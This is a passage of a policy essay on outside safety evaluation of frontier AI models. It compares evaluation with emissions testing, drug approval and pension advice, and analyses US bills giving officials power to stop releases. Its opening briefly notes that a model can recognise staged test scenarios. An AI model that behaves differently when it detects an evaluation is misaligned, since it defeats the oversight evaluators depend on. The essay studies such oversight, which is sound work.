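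Evaluators could still adapt roadside measurement to AI. They could study a sample of real conversations, with users' privacy protected, or test a hosted model through ordinary accounts without identifying themselves. Real conversations would be more reliable, since a model can recognise a staged scenario whichever account it comes from. Neither method works before the model has users. But an AI developer's internal agents work on the company's own network, so evaluators could observe real use there well before release.

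### Drug side effects that trials miss

Drug approval involves more than one check. In the United States, a company normally tests a new drug in three phases of human trials, each usually larger than the last. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block a trial before it starts, and after the trials it decides whether the company may sell the drug.

The process keeps many bad drugs off the market. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, although many fail because they don't work or because the company loses interest. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more safety data on thalidomide, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

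But even this process leaves many safety problems undiscovered. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) and public safety communications. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 new drugs have safety issues after FDA approval* reports that 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events, typically about four years after approval.

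The Hospitalist explains that most of the main trials behind a drug approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the calculation used earlier for AI tests, a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, the side effect will harm about 200 of them.

A third of the drugs had safety events after approval, but these varied greatly in severity. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) lists 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals, out of 222 approved drugs. Most of the later review produced advice for doctors and patients on using the drugs more safely.

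### Speed, deadlines and the cost of waiting

Hurried approval may be part of the problem. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline and among those given accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market on earlier evidence. Psychiatric drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) also had more events.

However, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others (rate ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.87). This doesn't mean that faster reviews make drugs safer, because reviewers can probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear, while difficult cases take until the deadline. The result suggests that the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality. It is also a reason to worry about AI bills that let a developer launch a model when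 the evaluator runs out of time, because the models with unfinished evaluations may be the most doubtful ones.

Slow approval can also harm patients by delaying their access to useful drugs. In 1992, Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies so that it could hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at no more than about 56,000 years, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. That figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, which accounted for 120 of the 123 safety events in Downing and colleagues' data.

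The same calculation is hard to make for AI. Delaying a drug that saves 12,000 lives a year by a month leads to about 1,000 deaths. Delaying a model by a month may do much less harm if people can use last month's model instead, or more if attackers elsewhere already have something equally capable.

The main American reform came before this study and left the approval decision in place. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, Congress gave the FDA the power in 2007 to require safety studies and label changes after approval. The agency also built a system for monitoring patients' health records. We can't tell from Downing and colleagues' study whether these changes reduced harm. Better monitoring may even have increased the number of events they counted, because the FDA warns only about dangers it has noticed.

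Their paper calls for continuous monitoring of new drugs throughout their lives. In Pharmacy Times, Downing adds that everyone involved in developing drugs should gather useful evidence before and after approval.

AI evaluators have some advantages over drug researchers. They can run a million tests without endangering a million patients, and if a model reaches 100 million people in a week, a rare failure could appear within days. But someone has to be monitoring for such failures, and developers may replace a model in much less than the four years it took for a typical drug problem to surface.

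The comparison breaks down for misuse, because patients suffer side effects by chance, while attackers look for a model's rare failures on purpose.

### What the reformers kept

Reformers kept the original check in all three fields. For pension transfers, Britain changed how advisers charge and added compensation. For cars, Europe extended emissions testing to the road and added checks on cars already sold. For drugs, the United States gave the FDA more power over products it had already approved.

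Reformers don't always keep the original check. Michigan could drop its second-opinion programme because the programme overlapped with the state's review of hospital admissions. Most pension transfers and new drugs had only one outside check, so dropping it would have left none before an irreversible decision.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often a single check fails, because each is well known for what the check missed. A field in which one check worked well for 50 years would attract far less attention. The cases are better evidence of how people discover that a required check is weak. FCA staff found the bad pension advice by reopening old files, university researchers exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars, and rare side effects emerged once many patients were taking the drugs. If a law required one evaluation of each AI model and no further outside review, regulators would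 have few ways of learning that the evaluations were poor until a model caused harm.

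## Who evaluates, who pays and who can stop a release

An outside evaluator may do poor work because it has too few staff or needs the developer's goodwill. Even good work achieves little if nobody with the power to delay a release acts on the findings. Requiring more evaluations doesn't solve these problems, and it worsens the staff shortage.

### A government evaluator

In the United States, the obvious public evaluator is CAISI, the Commerce Department body that already tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year, the amount the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows, according to a June explainer from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's two sponsors.

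If CAISI spent its whole $15 million budget on evaluating 20 models a year, it would have $750,000 for each. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most limited kind of audit costs less than that and a moderate one costs more. With $100 million, CAISI would have $5 million for each model. Placing staff inside companies would use up the money faster. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, placing six at each of five developers would take the entire $15 million.

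A government evaluator does not depend on AI developers for business, and it can use secret intelligence about attackers' aims. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. The lack of clearances is easier to fix than the lack of capacity, since the government already grants clearances to employees of defence contractors.

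Government agencies can also be slow. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it. A legal deadline prevents that kind of delay, but if the developer may release a model once the deadline passes, an overloaded agency will let some models through unexamined.

This can happen even to an agency that looks large enough. Suppose it has three teams, each review takes a team 30 days, and the law allows 60 days including an extension. The teams could complete about 36 reviews a year, which would be enough for 20 models if they arrived evenly, but rivals often launch at about the same time. If seven models arrive in one week, the agency finishes three by day 30 and three more by day 60, and the deadline for the seventh passes before anyone has looked at it. The agency could limit the harm by starting with any model whose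 weights the developer plans to publish.

### Licensed private evaluators

The main alternative is an independent verification organization, a private company that the government licenses to check developers' safety work. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House in July, contains the most detailed version of this plan. A developer would have to hire a licensed verifier if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

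The verifier would assess the developer continuously, including its internal use of models, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a finished report before officials saw it. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the verifier would have to report any significant limits on its access.

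Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than lawmakers can rewrite a statute. The government would set the goal of adequate protection against catastrophic risk and revoke the licences of verifiers whose work fails.

Under the plan, officials would have six months to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, developers would have up to a year to hire one. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin.

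Sexton warns that poorly designed verifiers could become rubber stamps, because the developers they audit pay them. The FRONTIER Act, like the Illinois law, would ban fees that depend on the result for its separate compliance audits. Such a ban would have prevented the worst incentive in British pension advice, but verifiers would still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the verifier $3 million on average, even though the fee for the report is fixed.

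### Making evaluators less dependent on developers

Assigning evaluators at random, as Anthropic suggests in its framework, would remove most of that problem, because the developer couldn't replace a harsh evaluator with a lenient one. One drawback is that an evaluator who knows a company's systems is more useful than a newcomer. Another is that a biology specialist can't simply take over a computer security investigation. Assigning a lead evaluator for a fixed term of, say, three years and letting it hire specialists would address both drawbacks fairly well. The developer should not be able to end the term early.

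Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act already has officials collect fees from large developers to run a register of them, so collecting more for evaluations would be a small administrative change. But pooling would do little if each developer still chose its own evaluator. Pooling also makes evaluators dependent on whoever controls the fund. A government that disliked a finding could cut the evaluator's budget, though setting the budget several years ahead would make that harder.

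Ratings could help a developer or an official choose a good evaluator, but how often an evaluator objects is a bad basis for a rating. Suppose two evaluators each review 20 randomly assigned models, and one objects to two while the other objects to six. Even if they were equally strict, a difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in four. Testing evaluators on models with planted faults would show more clearly, and with fewer reviews, how good they are.

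The threat of losing a licence deters careless verifiers less than it sounds, because disasters are rare. If a careless verifier has a 2% chance each year of a failure bad enough to lose its licence, it has an 82% chance of keeping the licence for ten years. The FRONTIER Act offers a better remedy, since officials could order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, without waiting for a disaster. They could also revoke a licence if the verifier departed from its approved methods or if those methods became obsolete.

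Lawsuits would be a weak check on licensed verifiers, because the bill would protect them from liability for catastrophes involving models they assessed unless someone proved that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small organisations might refuse the work without some protection, but the protection makes it more important that officials actually repeat some of the assessments.

An evaluator's staff may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing. A cooling-off period would make them wait before accepting one. A long ban on joining any AI developer could drive people out of a field that has few experienced evaluators. A ban of a year or two that covers only the companies a person has assessed seems more sensible. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to audit their own staff for conflicts of interest, but it leaves the detailed rules to officials.

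California adopted laws on verification standards and a registry of evaluators in September 2026. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can be exempt if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. A public registry could make that harder to claim. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in this area. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive.

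### The bills before Congress in December

Trahan had not released the full text of the revised FRONTIER Act by November 29, so the procedures and deadlines given here come from the July version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of the main bills, reports that the revised version still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

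Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The act also uses private verifiers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law requiring every company to have them.

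The SAFE AI Act would put the government's own evaluators inside the companies. They would test models both before internal use and before release, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could use an emergency power to block a release. The bill is still a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues note that the Secretary would get this power almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

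A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore seems not to cover the incident that prompted it, a break-in at Hugging Face that began inside a test of an unreleased model.

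### A disputed finding two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a hosted model on March 15. On March 1, an outside evaluator reports that in 3 of 40 trials the model gave amateurs usable help with a difficult step in making a pathogen. The developer replies that the graders were too generous and that a new filter would have blocked the answers. Forty trials are too few to settle the dispute, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and there is no time to repeat them properly before launch.

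Under today's voluntary arrangements, the developer decides whether to release a system. OpenAI's blueprint would leave that decision with the developer but require it to publish the evaluation's finding and its own reply.

Under the FRONTIER Act, much depends on whether the verifier considers the risk "imminent". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It defines an imminent one as "present or impending". Read literally, this could include the risk from a model that makes an attack noticeably more likely from launch, even if nobody is known to be planning one. Fathom seems to read the word more narrowly, since it wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

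If the verifier decides on March 1 that the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary by March 4. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and could then issue a provisional order. If the developer receives the order on March 10, it has until March 20 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order expires on April 24 at the latest unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. Except for constitutional claims, the developer can't challenge the order in court until it becomes final. The launch could therefore be delayed by more than five weeks before the developer can bring an ordinary court case.

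If the verifier thinks the risk is serious but not imminent, the procedure is too slow to affect the launch. Suppose the finding overturns an earlier favourable assessment, and the verifier sends a supplemental report to the developer and the government on March 1. The developer has until March 8 to say what it will do, and the verifier has until March 15 to comment. The developer's formal response reaches the government by March 22, a week after the launch. The bill would fine a developer for failing to respond, but not just for rejecting the verifier's advice, although later regulations could require some corrections.

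An order on March 22 could still restrict a hosted model. If the developer had published the weights on March 15, the order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

If the NSA began its 30-day review on February 13, the American AI Security Act would instead let it extend the review to April 14 and recommend a fix, which the developer would generally have to make before launching. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not launch without approval, so an unresolved dispute would hold up the developer.

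Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators would probably have seen the problem earlier, when the developer wanted to start using the model internally. The dispute would then be about whether the result breached a government standard. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but this might not cover this case, because a person would be taking the harmful action.

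Anthropic's framework offers fines, bans on further deployment and court enforcement as ways to make its rules binding. Any of these would work only if officials acted on the finding within two weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes stronger legislation that Dario Amodei outlined on November 30, which includes independent safety testing and government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe.

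| Design | Who could stop the March 15 launch | If nobody resolves the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, or OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | The launch goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The launch goes ahead unless there is an order |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | The launch could wait until April 14 |
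| MONITOR Act | Whoever must approve the model | The launch waits |
| SAFE AI draft | Commerce Secretary | Depends on whether the model meets the standard |
| Anthropic's framework | Government, if the law includes a ban | The launch goes ahead unless officials act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, before an incident | The launch goes ahead |

### Whether a stop also covers internal use

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so a developer waiting for permission to release a model may still be able to use it for research. The SAFE AI draft would also cover internal use and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

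Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. The FRONTIER Act has no routine wait, but an emergency order could stop development or internal use. Unless the order specified otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

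### Ignoring the evaluator or putting pressure on it

The argument for a binding result is that a developer doesn't pay for most of the harm it may cause. Suppose the pathogen finding has a 20% chance of being right and, if it is, a launch on March 15 will do $1 billion of damage on average. The expected harm is then $200 million, so waiting a month to settle the question is better for society if the delay costs $50 million. But if the developer expects lawsuits to make it pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost from launching is $20 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so it has a financial reason to ignore the evaluator.

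If the result is binding, a developer facing a $50 million loss has reason to spend far more on fighting the finding than the evaluator earns in a year. It can hire experts to attack the methods or ask politicians to intervene. An evaluator that can stop a release therefore needs more protection than one that only gives advice. Without that protection, the evaluator may object less often. This is one possible reason why American doctors giving second opinions objected least in the states where an objection stopped payment.

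Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier makes the finding, and the Commerce Secretary decides whether to stop the model. This protects the verifier from some of the blame for a delay, but it gives the decision to a political appointee.

Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Anthropic's Fable 5 but faced no order like the one that restricted Fable 5 in June, and asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic. Under the bill, Congress would receive a provisional order and its preliminary basis within three days, and the developer could see the evidence at a hearing. But the Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, which can last 45 days. The June restrictions lasted only 18 days. If the Secretary had rescinded a similar order early, the bill would have required a published explanation of the rescission, but the public might still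 never have learned why the Secretary issued the order.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason for the restriction, such as export control.

Written safety standards would make favouritism easier to detect, because outsiders could check whether officials treated two similar models alike. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for government standards and mandatory independent audits. However, an early standard could measure the wrong thing, and officials could be slow to correct it. The FRONTIER Act is more cautious. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must apply any relevant methods the department has published, but doesn't have to publish any.

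A power to stop a model also needs penalties large enough to deter violations. Violating an emergency order could cost a developer $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. A developer earning $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, might accept fines of 10% or 20% of its revenue for a few weeks to stay ahead of a rival. The FRONTIER Act's prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations would probably deter executives more.

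Political influence can also lead an official to do nothing. The July text requires the Secretary to explain an order but not a decision not to act on a verifier's warning. State attorneys general could choose to receive the same warnings, which would make the warnings harder to suppress, but the attorneys general couldn't issue an emergency order themselves. A simple improvement would be to require the Secretary to answer each warning in writing within a week and send the answer to Congress.
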